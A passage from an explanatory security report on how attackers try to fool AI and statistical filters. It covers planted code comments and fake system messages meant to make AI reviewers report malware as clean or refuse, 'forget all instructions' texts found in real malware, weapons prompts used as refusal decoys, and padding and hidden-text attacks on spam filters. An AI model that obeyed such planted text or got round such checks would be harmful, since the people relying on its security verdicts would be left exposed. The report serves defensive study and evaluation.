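| Llama3.1-8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |

Llama intervened more often in honest conversations than in scams. Among the scams, it intervened in 32.5% of those written in an openly suspicious style but only 17.5% of those in a neutral style. Claude's first intervention identified the correct problem in 81.3% of scams, whichever style they used. This is good evidence that a model can identify a scam regardless of tone when the conversation and background information contain the relevant facts. But when the contact had no control over the property, Claude intervened in 51 of 60 cases and identified the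 problem correctly in only 16.

Judging a single message leaves out timing, which matters because a warning is of little use after the renter has paid. In the experiment, whenever Claude or either GPT model intervened, it did so before the scammer asked for documents or money. A model can also recognise a problem without acting on it. When GPT-4.1-mini received complete conversations, it correctly identified 31 of the 60 contacts who lacked authority, yet advised the renter to continue every time, so a system that relied only on its recommendations would have let all of them through.

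The conversations were synthetic, and the scammer followed a fixed script regardless of the advice. A real scammer could answer a request for verification with a forged document or a plausible excuse, so the 96.3% may not hold for real scams.

### Checking the claims

The best defense against well-written phishing is to check what the message claims. An attacker can choose any wording but still needs the recipient to do something, such as open a link or send money to a particular account. The guard can compare the sender's address with earlier correspondence and find out where the link leads. Neither check depends on how well the message is written. In code, a comment that calls a function safe is also a claim to check.

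Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, gave two models 23,100 emails, first with only the subject and body, then with the sender, links and attachment names as well. With the extra information, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 215 valid emails as phishing, down from 398, and 13 phishing emails as valid, down from 33. It got worse at recognising spam because it accepted more unwanted advertising as valid mail, but that matters less for security.

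The improvement is probably larger than a company would see. Most of the emails were machine-written variants, and a language model had supplied many of the links. The dataset's rules allowed phishing variants to use only invented or look-alike web domains, while honest ones could use a company's real domain. But real phishing often uses pages on reputable services. In an example from *ChatSpamDetector* (2024), an email claimed to come from Amazon's customer support, but its link led to a script hosted by Google. GPT-4 detected the mismatch when given the email's technical headers along with its text.

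*PiMRef* (2025) checks the organisation a sender claims to represent against a database of the domains that belong to it, so software can disprove a false claim. The check fails if the sender never clearly claims an identity, although such a message is also less convincing. The database also can't list every legitimate exception, such as an outside contractor who writes on a company's behalf from another address.

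Fact-checking also requires the facts to be available. PiMRef was one of the ten detectors in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, and it scored between −0.02 and 0.16, close to chance, on each of eight sets of phishing messages written or rewritten by machines. Chen and colleagues note that the benchmark focused on text and that missing information from real email systems may have affected the results. If that information included sender addresses, PiMRef had little to compare.

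### Example: an urgent payment request

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email in the name of a regular supplier. It says an invoice is overdue, deliveries will stop unless the company pays today, and the clerk can pay through a link. Assume that 1% of such requests are fraudulent and that clues occur at the rates below. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Clue | Fraudulent requests | Honest requests | Ratio |
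|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Address differs from the supplier's earlier emails | 80% | 1% | 80 |
| Link leads to an unfamiliar site | 70% | 2% | 35 |

The odds of fraud start at 1 to 99. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Urgent wording raises the probability of fraud only from 1% to about 2%, because suppliers with unpaid invoices also write urgently. A filter that blocked the email on this evidence would be wrong about 98 times out of 100.

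If the address is also new, the probability rises to about 62%, and if the link leads to an unfamiliar site as well, it reaches 98%. If instead the address matches two years of correspondence and the link opens the supplier's usual payment page, the probability falls to about 0.1%, even though the email contains the same words.

Real clues are not fully independent. An attacker who has taken over the supplier's mailbox will pass the sender check, and can leave out the link and give new bank details instead. The clerk then has to compare the account number with the one on file and, if they differ, call the supplier on a known phone number.

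## Can text addressed to the model talk it out of a verdict?

Attackers write most deceptive emails for human readers, but when a language model inspects an item first, they can write for the model too. In source code, they can do this in comments, which are notes that the computer skips when it runs the program but that a model sees if it reads the whole file.

Such text is a form of prompt injection, which is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and the suspect file as one stream of text. An operator can put markers around the file and tell the model that everything between them is data, but an attacker can put fake markers inside the file. The model then has to infer from the text which sentences come from the operator.

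### Reassurance, commands and refusals

An attacker who addresses the model may be trying to reassure it, command it or stop it. An attacker reassures the model by making a false claim about the code, for example that a security team has approved it. If the model accepts the claim, it completes the inspection but reaches the wrong verdict. An attacker who commands the model tells it to abandon the inspection and report the file as clean, which works only if the model obeys the attacker instead of the operator.

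The attacker can also try to prevent any verdict. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons. If an attacker puts such a request in a comment, the model may decline to process the whole file. Fake error messages could also prevent a verdict if the model responds as though its session had failed.

### An experiment with code comments

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested whether comments can stop a model from reporting a vulnerability. Thornton wrote 100 programs, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, each with one known vulnerability. The code stayed the same while the comments varied in eight ways:

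- no comments
- accurate comments, including warnings about the vulnerability
- neutral comments that didn't mention security
- misleading comments that described unsafe code as safe
- adversarial comments, which claimed that reviewers had approved the code or that another system dealt with the danger
- forged review records with named reviewers
- long, accurate comments on harmless code, with a brief dismissal of the vulnerable part
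- false technical arguments that cited real security standards

Thornton used the last three kinds on only 30 of the programs. Five commercial models reviewed the programs under three sets of instructions: a plain request to find vulnerabilities, the same request with a warning not to trust comments, and a fixed procedure for tracing data through the code. Thornton gave three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only the uncommented and adversarial versions, with the plain request. This came to 9,366 evaluations, of which 417 failed, mostly because one provider's service was unstable.

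The table shows the results for the plain request. "Newly missed" counts vulnerabilities that a model detected in the uncommented code but missed when the adversarial comments were present, and "newly detected" counts the reverse.

| Model | No comments | Adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
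| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

To test for an effect, Thornton looked only at the programs on which a model's result changed. If the comments made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, as with a coin toss. With *b* newly missed vulnerabilities and *c* newly detected ones, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

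$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. The lowest value was DeepSeek Chat's, at 14/64 or about 0.22, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even there, the comments coincided with better detection. Across all eight models, 48 vulnerabilities were newly missed and 53 newly detected.

Claude's result changed on only one program, so the comments are unlikely to have a large effect on it. Llama's changed on 23, so its data are compatible with a true drop of about ten percentage points. Thornton ran each combination only once, so some of the changes may be random.

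The warning not to trust comments seemed to help. Together, the commercial models newly missed 14 vulnerabilities with the plain request, 10 with the fixed procedure and 4 with the warning. Thornton suggests that the procedure made it harder for models to detect problems it didn't cover, such as errors in the program's logic.

The more elaborate deception, which used forged records and technical arguments, did no better than the simple kind. Detection was higher with these comments than on the full set of uncommented programs, but Thornton attributes most of that gap to program difficulty. Only 30 programs received the elaborate comments, and they were easier than the rest. They included no Java, and the commercial models detected 98.0% of their vulnerabilities without any comments, compared with 90.5% for the other 70 programs.

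The misleading comments may deserve more attention than they got. Every commercial model's vulnerability detection rate was one to four points lower with them than with no comments. The differences are small enough to be chance, but these comments only misdescribed the code and did not appeal to the reviewer.

Models are easier to manipulate in some other tasks. Thornton cites earlier work in which planted comments made models write vulnerable code in about 76% of attempts, and another study in which simple hidden instructions biased machine-written reviews of scientific papers in up to 100% of cases. A plausible explanation is that a code reviewer can compare a comment with the code beside it, whereas the quality of a paper is partly a matter of opinion, but the experiment didn't test this.

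### Four defences

Thornton then tried four defences on four of the commercial models, in another 4,646 evaluations:

- **Comment stripping** removes all comments before the model reads the code.
- **Two passes** show the model the code with and without comments, and count a vulnerability found in either pass.
- **Static-analysis hints** tell the model what a conventional code-checking tool has flagged and ask it to verify the finding.
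- **Comment screening** searches for about 30 suspicious patterns and warns the model if any appear.

| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Sonar Pro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Comment stripping | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| Two passes | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| Static-analysis hints | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
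| Comment screening | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 95.1% |

The hints did best, but the test favoured them because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that conventional tools could detect every vulnerability in the collection. On real code, these tools miss some vulnerabilities and raise false alarms, and the experiment doesn't show how often a model would accept a false alarm as real. The hints also take less computation than two passes because the model reads the code only once.

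The gains over the undefended models are probably smaller than they look. The defended rates come from about 290 evaluations per model and defence, so they must combine several kinds of comment, apparently including those used only on the 30 easier programs. The undefended rates for each model cover one kind of comment on all 100 programs. Thornton also reports that the hints recovered 27 of 57 earlier misses, although the undefended rates in the table imply fewer than 30 misses.

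Thornton advises against comment stripping, arguing that it deprives weaker models of useful context. Honest comments may well help a weak model, but this experiment is poor evidence of how much detection would suffer without them, because the comments it stripped were the attacker's. The clearest evidence for the advice is that stripping lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%. But DeepSeek had also scored 89% on the uncommented code, so stripping only undid an improvement that may have been chance. Sonar Pro's rate fell by one point, and Thornton did not test the defences on the open-weight models, which were much weaker than either.

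Comment screening caught none of the vulnerabilities that the models had missed earlier. Thornton attributes those misses to hard vulnerabilities, not deception. For example, four of the five commercial models missed a program that leaked a secret through the time it took to check a password, even when the code had no comments.

### What the experiment leaves out

The programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, so even the longest comments had little code to hide. One person wrote both the programs and the comments. The comments stayed fixed, whereas a real attacker could revise them until a particular model failed. All the programs were vulnerable, so the experiment could not measure a false-positive rate.

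The scoring could also conceal some successful attacks. Software counted a vulnerability as detected if the model's answer contained one of several preset keywords. An answer that accepted and repeated the attacker's denial of a vulnerability could contain a keyword and so count as a detection. Thornton checked 14 answers to the more elaborate comments and found one such case.

Thornton's experiment concerned vulnerabilities, not malware. Thornton also required comments that a human reviewer might find plausible, which ruled out blatant commands to ignore earlier instructions. The results therefore mainly concern reassuring comments and show little about commands or attempts to cause a refusal, which are common in real malware.

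### Attempts in real malware

In June 2025, someone anonymously uploaded a half-finished malicious program called Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained a command to forget all earlier instructions and report that there was no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that, in tests, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the command and continued the analysis. According to SC Media's *Prompt injection in malware sample targets AI code analysis tools* (2025), o3 explicitly recognised the command as an attempt to manipulate a language model. Check Point considered the command crude, so its failure is weak evidence that better ones would fail.

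The security company Koi later found a similar attempt in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, an npm package that imitated a popular code-checking add-on and stole passwords and access keys. The attacker had written a command to forget everything and an assurance that the code was legitimate and tested. The program never used this text, which was there only to be read. Koi's scanner looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools, and it detected the package because of this text. Koi doesn't know whether the text ever fooled another scanner.

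The package had nearly 17,000 downloads and had remained available for almost two years after a security project reported an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. The attacker's message may have had nothing to do with this, since the registry had not removed the reported version and vulnerability databases did not list the newer ones.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt in a Mac backdoor, which it attributes with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The attackers inserted 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, formatted like the instructions an analysis tool gives its model. They wanted the model to abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis.

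SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on a model. It notes that VirusTotal's conventional scanners had not detected the program, but those scanners don't follow written messages, so this isn't evidence that the messages worked. Apple's built-in protection identified the file by its fingerprint, which works regardless of any text inside it.

Also in June 2026, attackers compromised 19 packages on PyPI in a campaign called Hades. They put a long comment before the data-stealing code in the malicious JavaScript file. Researchers at the security company Socket, cited by SC Media, found that the comment included a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, probably to trigger a refusal. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) cites another company, StepSecurity, which instead describes the comment as telling the model to ignore the code and report it as clean.

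The two descriptions are compatible, because *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis that mentions both fake instructions and forbidden content. The two parts could work against each other, since a model that refuses to answer won't report the code as clean. But an attacker may not care which one works if the scanner treats a refusal as a pass.

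None of these accounts identifies a scanner that the comment defeated. Zscaler lists a false clean verdict as "observed", but it observed only the instruction to give one. Despite its title, *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026) doesn't name a scanner that gave up, but it does mention a separate test by a CrowdStrike team in which a short inserted text made Google's command-line assistant overlook malicious code. The paper gives no figures for that test, but the result is a reason not to conclude from Skynet that commands always fail.

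The most recent case is GuardBreaker, a trick that the security company ESET found and named. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) reported it in August. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that installed a malware downloader. In a comment in the script, the attackers asked for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET concludes that they wanted a model scanning the script to refuse before it reached the malicious code, but does not claim that any scanner did so.

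Of the five cases, Skynet's is the only one whose text researchers tested on models, and it failed. But researchers can only describe malware that somebody has caught, so a program that such text helped past every inspection would be missing from the record. The cases are good evidence that attackers now expect language models to inspect their code, but weak evidence of how often the text works.

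### What triggers a refusal

Experiments on refusals are small, and their results differ. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reconstruct readable code from a harmless program that drew graphs. Seven exploratory tests added text such as false comments, legal threats and references to weapons. The model dismissed the additions as unused code or prompt injection and carried on. But it refused in all three repeated tests when the program contained functions that worked like malware.

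The wording of the operator's request mattered too. When Guzmán Lorenzo presented a harmless program as a security task, the model refused in all five tests. A company that asks a model to examine malware has to mention security, so its request could contribute to a refusal. These tests cover one family of models, and the task was to reconstruct code, not to judge whether it was malicious.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems and found that three models refused 12.2% of requests. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. Malware analysts can hardly avoid such words. In a smaller test, *Acoda* (2026) found that alarming text inside code made two small open-weight models refuse, but in fewer than half of their answers.

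Weapons-related comments may therefore cause one model to refuse and have no effect on another. If one model ignores the text, a company can't assume that a scanner using a different model is safe. The scanner may also refuse when the attacker has added nothing.

### Why persuasion and refusal need different defences

Text urging an AI reviewer to trust a piece of code often exposes the attacker, because ordinary code seldom contains it, as Koi's detection shows. When researchers added 1,000 reassuring comments to each malicious script, five of Cloudflare's seven models flagged more of the scripts, but 20 comments cut another model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Some honest projects contain instructions for AI tools, so such text should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic block.

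A refusal is different because an attacker can trigger it without deceiving the model. A model could identify a request for weapons advice as a decoy and still decline to continue. Improving its ability to detect malicious code won't help if it never gives a verdict. Warning it to distrust comments may not help either, since the subject alone may trigger the refusal.

A refusal is easier for the defender to catch than a false "benign" verdict, which looks the same as a correct one. Software can detect that a verdict is missing and send the file for another check, as both ESET and Zscaler recommend. If the system instead lets files through when the verdict is missing, the attacker succeeds without having to persuade the model that the file is safe.

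## How has harmless text been used to get past email filters?

Attackers can also defeat a filter without making claims to it or giving it commands. Spammers were adding ordinary text to their messages years before anyone used a language model as a filter. This harmless material around the malicious signal is called padding, and adding so much of it that the detector misses the signal is called flooding. The tactic first worked on filters that used simple arithmetic, so their failure is easy to explain.

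### Adding up the words

A statistical spam filter learns from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in honest messages. The best-known kind, called naive Bayes, multiplies the odds for each word, as the unpaid-invoice example did for each clue. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, so for a message with words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on,

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid \text{message})}{P(\text{honest}\mid \text{message})} = \log_2\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{honest})} + \sum_i \log_2\frac{P(w_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid \text{honest})}$$

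The unit is the bit, and each bit doubles or halves the odds.

Suppose spam and honest mail are equally common, and a message contains five suspicious words, each 8 times as likely to appear in spam as in honest mail. Since 8 is 2³, each word adds 3 bits of evidence, for a total of 15 bits, or odds of 32,768 to 1 that the message is spam. The spammer keeps those words and adds harmless ones that are each twice as likely to appear in honest mail, so each subtracts one bit. Fifteen harmless words bring the odds to even, and a sixteenth makes the message more likely to be honest than spam. If the filter blocks only messages that it rates at least 99% likely to be spam, nine harmless words are enough to get past it.

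Repeating a harmless word helps the spammer against some filters but not others. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that SpamBayes and DSPAM ignored repeats within a message, while POPFile counted every occurrence. Against such a filter, one harmless word repeated 16 times could in principle have the same effect as the 16 different words in the example.

Paul Graham, whose techniques SpamBayes used, doubted that padding spam with harmless words was a serious threat. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) recounts his argument that outweighing a word like "viagra" would take many very innocent words, such as the names of the recipient's friends or terms from their job, which a spammer has no way of knowing. The argument is a good one when a filter is trained on one person's mail. But if a provider trains a single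 filter on everyone's mail, the same harmless words will work on all its users.

Early tests gave mixed results. Bhowmick and Hazarika describe one in which adding random words to spam got it past SpamBayes but not past CRM114, another open-source filter. Adding common words worked even better against SpamBayes but still had little effect on CRM114.

### The "good word" attack

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), the study that later work usually cites, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both the naive Bayes filter and the maximum entropy filter add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter's training chooses the weights jointly to separate the two kinds of mail. They set both filters to a false-positive rate of 10%, which is high, though they blame part of it on users' labelling mistakes.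 They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be caught. So much spam already contained random words that an arbitrary word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail. Adding common English words did help, but it took about 850 to 2,100 of them, which makes a message very long.

The spammer did much better by choosing words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. Anyone could find these by comparing public collections of text, such as old news articles, with a public archive of spam. With the best collection for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. But the best collection for one filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer without access to the filter wouldn't know which to use.

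An attacker with an account on the service can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The table shows how much this helps.

| Attacker's access | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None, public text only | 112 | 149 |
| 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it gave a few words very large weights, and adding its most innocent word alone moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to being let through. A company that compared the two filters only on ordinary mail would have chosen the one that was easier to defeat with test messages.

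Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable for a spammer who wants to get ten million emails past a filter. Even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts.

The figures in the table are estimates from average word weights, but Lowd and Meek also tried the attack on actual spam. They used test messages to find lists of 1,000 words, then added as many as 100 words from these lists to each spam message. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, depending on the list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less.

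Retraining the filters on examples of the padded spam brought both back to roughly their original performance, but the padding in the final test came from the same word lists as the padding in the retraining examples. A spammer could look for new words, though Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster. Bhowmick and Hazarika also warn that a filter trained on padded spam can learn to treat the padding words as signs of spam, and so block honest messages that contain them. The retraining results show how much spam the filters blocked, but not how many honest messages they blocked.

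Other defences aimed to give harmless words less weight. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to ignore common words, or to treat as neutral any word an attacker could easily guess. Another approach split each email into segments, so that harmless text in one couldn't simply cancel the suspicious words in another. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) cites two studies that found filters that did this withstood good-word attacks better than the usual ones.

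Lowd and Meek considered having filters look for lists of unrelated words, but thought spammers could easily disguise the lists. A spammer could copy paragraphs that happened to contain the right words, or have a language model write sentences around them, which was ambitious in 2005 but is trivial now.

### Tests on neural filters

Neural filters consider the order and context of words, so adding harmless words to spam might not offset the suspicious ones. Tang and Li (2025) tested this in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, using GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models that they trained as spam filters. They used a simpler classifier to identify words typical of legitimate email, so the attack required no access to the language models. They found 11 such words for one collection of emails and 23 for another, then added them to spam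 as a list or in made-up sentences.

After two rounds of training, the filters missed 1% to 3% of ordinary spam. When harmless words were added to the spam, the filters missed all of it if the words came at the beginning of the email, 33% to 52% if they came after the first sentence, and 2% to 10% if they came at the end. Turning the words into sentences made little consistent difference.

The model missed less spam when the added words came later in an email. Tang and Li suggest this is because the opening of an email shapes how a model interprets the rest, but truncation may be a simpler explanation. Their software cut every email to 32 tokens. The added words were mostly rare names and technical terms, which tend to take up several tokens each, so at the start of an email they could have pushed most or all of the spam out of the model's input. At the end of a longer email, the added words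 would have been cut off. Truncation would therefore produce the same pattern even if the words had no persuasive effect.

Tang and Li didn't test neutral words of the same length, which would have helped separate the two explanations. Their result is a warning for anyone who runs a filter with such a short input, but it is weak evidence about current models, which can process a whole email of normal length.

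Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six neural filters, including a smaller version of BERT, on spam emails with one harmless sentence added to each. They report that all six were highly resilient, but their detailed results are hard to reconcile with that summary. Attackers now use far more padding than one sentence.

### Text the recipient never sees

Visible padding, such as a stray paragraph about linguistics, may make an email's recipient suspicious. Attackers can avoid this by hiding the padding, a technique called text salting. Many emails are written in HTML, the language of web pages, so their source contains both text and instructions for displaying it. The recipient sees only the rendered page, but a filter may read the source. An attacker can therefore include text that reaches the filter but is invisible to the recipient, for instance by making it tiny or the same colour as the background.

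From March 2024 to July 2025, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, monitored the use of hidden text in email. Attackers put it most often in the body, but also in attachments, the header and the preview line that an inbox shows beside the subject.

In some of Talos's examples, attackers put invisible characters between the letters of a brand name so that a filter looking for the name wouldn't find it. This isn't padding in the sense used here, because it breaks up the name instead of surrounding it with harmless text. In other examples, they added whole hidden sentences or paragraphs. A fake PayPal message contained a cheerful hidden line about an order, and an English phishing email contained hidden French words that, according to Talos, confused Microsoft's language detection. That confusion could matter if a filter applies different rules to different languages, but it doesn't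 show that the email reached anyone's inbox.

Hidden text could itself be a sign of spam. Talos searched about a month of emails for common hiding methods and found them far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. The sample contained only emails that Cisco's customers had reclassified, so the proportions may differ in ordinary mail. Legitimate senders also hide content, such as tracking images and alternative layouts for phones, so a filter that blocked every email with hidden content would block many newsletters.

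Talos also demonstrated the tactic on a language model, GPT-4o mini. Given the full source of a phishing email, the model described its intent as "neutral", and a small amount of hidden text changed this to "positive". When asked about the email's sentiment, the model first answered that it requested an action. With different hidden text, it answered that the email was scheduling a meeting. (The two questions seem to have been mixed up, since "positive" is a sentiment and scheduling a meeting is an intent.)

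These examples show that text the recipient can't see can change a small model's description of an email. But there were only two examples, and the model wasn't asked whether the email was phishing. A complete filter would also check the sender and the links. Talos calls the effect on email defences "underexplored".

### Newsletters and fiction

A post by Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email security company Sublime Security, describes the long hidden texts mentioned earlier. IT Brew dates the post to 5 May 2026. In the first of their two cases, a fake warning about a cloud storage account contained hidden text from a real Adidas newsletter. They think the attacker chose this text because filters had let the original newsletter through.

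In the second case, a fake health insurance announcement contained a few hundred words of fiction in which colleagues calmly discuss how to improve a guide. Bertiger and Wescott traced the text to a website for romance novels. They suggest the attacker wanted the email to resemble the stories writers send to their subscribers.

Bertiger and Wescott class both cases as prompt injection because the text was meant to influence a model. But neither text gave the model an instruction, so a defence that looks for commands would miss both. Bertiger and Wescott say they seldom see explicit commands like "ignore previous instructions" in email (less than 1%).

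Sublime caught both emails. In the first, the evidence included the impersonated brand, urgent wording, suspicious links and a sender who had never written before. In the second, Sublime's automated analyst also identified the irrelevant story as an attempt to evade filters. Bertiger and Wescott say such padding could sway a verdict if the hidden text is rich enough and the other signs of phishing are weak. That is plausible, but neither of their cases is an example of it.

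### One million detected messages

The largest figure comes from the email security company Barracuda, which reported in July 2026 that it had detected more than a million phishing emails with hidden text since April. The emails were part of a campaign that offered expiring reward points and gift cards. They came from hacked websites or look-alike domains that the attackers had set up to pass standard sender authentication. The hidden text consisted of stories, conversations or project notes. Barracuda warns that language models let attackers write a different story for every email at almost no cost.

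Barracuda also says that hidden text can change how a language model judges an email's purpose and risk, but reports no test of this. It doesn't say how many of the emails got past a filter, either. The summary in OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, nevertheless says that the emails bypassed traditional and AI-powered filters, whereas Barracuda had said that it detected them and that the attackers designed them to fool such filters.

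A count of detected messages is not enough to calculate the detection rate. A million detected emails could be 99% of those sent, with about 10,000 missed, or 10%, with 9 million missed.

Such counts can also depend heavily on a single campaign. Microsoft (2026) was searching email for prompt injection written in invisible characters when it found finance-themed phishing that used the same characters to evade filters. Until 8 February 2026, a few thousand messages a day matched its search. The number rose about a hundredfold the next day and peaked at over 2.3 million on 11 February. The increase shows how quickly attackers can use a hiding technique at scale, but the counts don't measure how many of the messages were delivered.

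Cisco, Sublime, Barracuda and Microsoft sell email security, which gives them the best view of real attacks but also a commercial reason to present a tactic as dangerous and their products as able to stop it. Like the malware cases, their examples include only attacks that somebody noticed. A fairer test would compare the same emails with and without the hidden text, as Cloudflare did with scripts.

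The reports are good evidence that attackers try text salting against current filters, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds. Adding the text takes so little effort that even a small chance of success would justify it, so the technique could be popular even if it rarely works. A filter could avoid the problem by judging only what the recipient sees, as a Barracuda analyst recommends in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026).

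### Quantity and content

A September 2026 experiment compared different kinds of padding. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) built a detector to protect AI assistants that read a user's email and can act on it, for example by sending a reply. It looks for emails that try to take control of the assistant. It combines several scores, mostly based on weighted words and phrases, with checks on whether an email asks for something the user didn't request.

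Adding random harmless emails to the attacks didn't lower the detection rate, and adding the ones the detector scored as least risky had only a modest effect. But when Hashmi and colleagues repeated the words with the most innocent weights, either before or after the attack, the detection rate fell, though they don't say by how much. For this last test, the attacker had to know the detector's weights, which a real attacker might have to work out from test messages, as in Lowd and Meek's study.

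The content of the added text mattered so much because the filter sums the evidence from each word. A random honest email contains some words that count slightly towards an attack and others that count slightly against, so adding more of it may barely change the total. The 16 words in the first example reversed the verdict because each was evidence of honesty. An attacker who knows the filter can therefore use fewer words. In Lowd and Meek's study, this knowledge reduced the number of words needed against a maximum entropy filter from 149 to 9.

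The amount of harmless text matters more if a filter scores the proportion of suspicious words, which is how Barracuda describes traditional spam filters. Five suspicious words make up 10% of a 50-word message, but only 1% after the attacker adds an irrelevant story of 450 neutral words.

Hashmi and colleagues also compared their detector with GPT-4.1-mini, but reported the padding test only for their own detector. Language models don't give each word a fixed weight, so the result doesn't show whether random padding could hide an attack from them.

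## What happens when malicious code is buried in a large benign file?

Attackers often don't have to write padding to hide malicious code, because ordinary web development produces it. Developers commonly use a bundler, a program that combines their own code with the libraries it depends on. Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) note in *CASHEWS* that the resulting file can be several megabytes long, with the developer's own code making up only a small fraction. A malicious script built this way is mostly code that legitimate projects also use.

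The most detailed evidence on how burying malicious code in a large benign file affects a language model's verdict comes from Cloudflare's test of 100 Workers, published in April 2026. Cloudflare set out to study deceptive comments but found that file size mattered much more.

### How Cloudflare ran the test

In March 2026, Cloudflare noticed a surge of scripts that used its machines as proxies to relay internet traffic for someone else. One script contained thousands of lines of comments addressed to AI reviewers, stating in English and several other languages that the file belonged to a legitimate private project and did nothing harmful.

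Cloudflare first ran a small test of 2,700 model calls. Each call contained a 2,000-token piece of code with the comments in one block at the top. The comments mostly backfired, and most of the cheaper models flagged more scripts with the comments than without them. Cloudflare then ran a larger test because an attacker can also scatter comments through a file, and a real auditor usually receives the whole script.

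This time Cloudflare took 100 scripts that its own blocking rules had caught and tested 23 variants of each. Software inserted 1 to 1,000 comments in English, Estonian, Arabic, Chinese or Russian at random points between statements. Seven models then judged each variant malicious or benign. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but describes three as "frontier" (flagship models) and four as "non-frontier" (faster and cheaper ones).

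Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls, but the 100 scripts, 23 variants and seven models would make only 16,100. Eight sets of answers would make exactly 18,400. Cloudflare also gives a detection rate of 70.8% for a group of three scripts, which is possible with eight sets of answers (17 out of 24) but not with seven (21 answers). Perhaps one model ran twice, or Cloudflare left an eighth model out of its results. Either way, the averages below are slightly uncertain.

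### Number and language of comments

The table shows the share of scripts that each model flagged, with the comments in English.

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
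| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Average | 68.0% | 67.4% | 74.6% |

Twenty comments made almost no difference to detection on average, which fits Thornton's finding that false reassurances didn't measurably reduce detection in short programs. But detection fell 23 points for one model and rose 10 for another. Cloudflare thinks detection rose with 1,000 comments because most models treated so many safety claims as a sign of fraud.

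The flagship models were no better than the cheap ones. They flagged an average of 63% of the scripts without comments, compared with 72% for the cheap ones.

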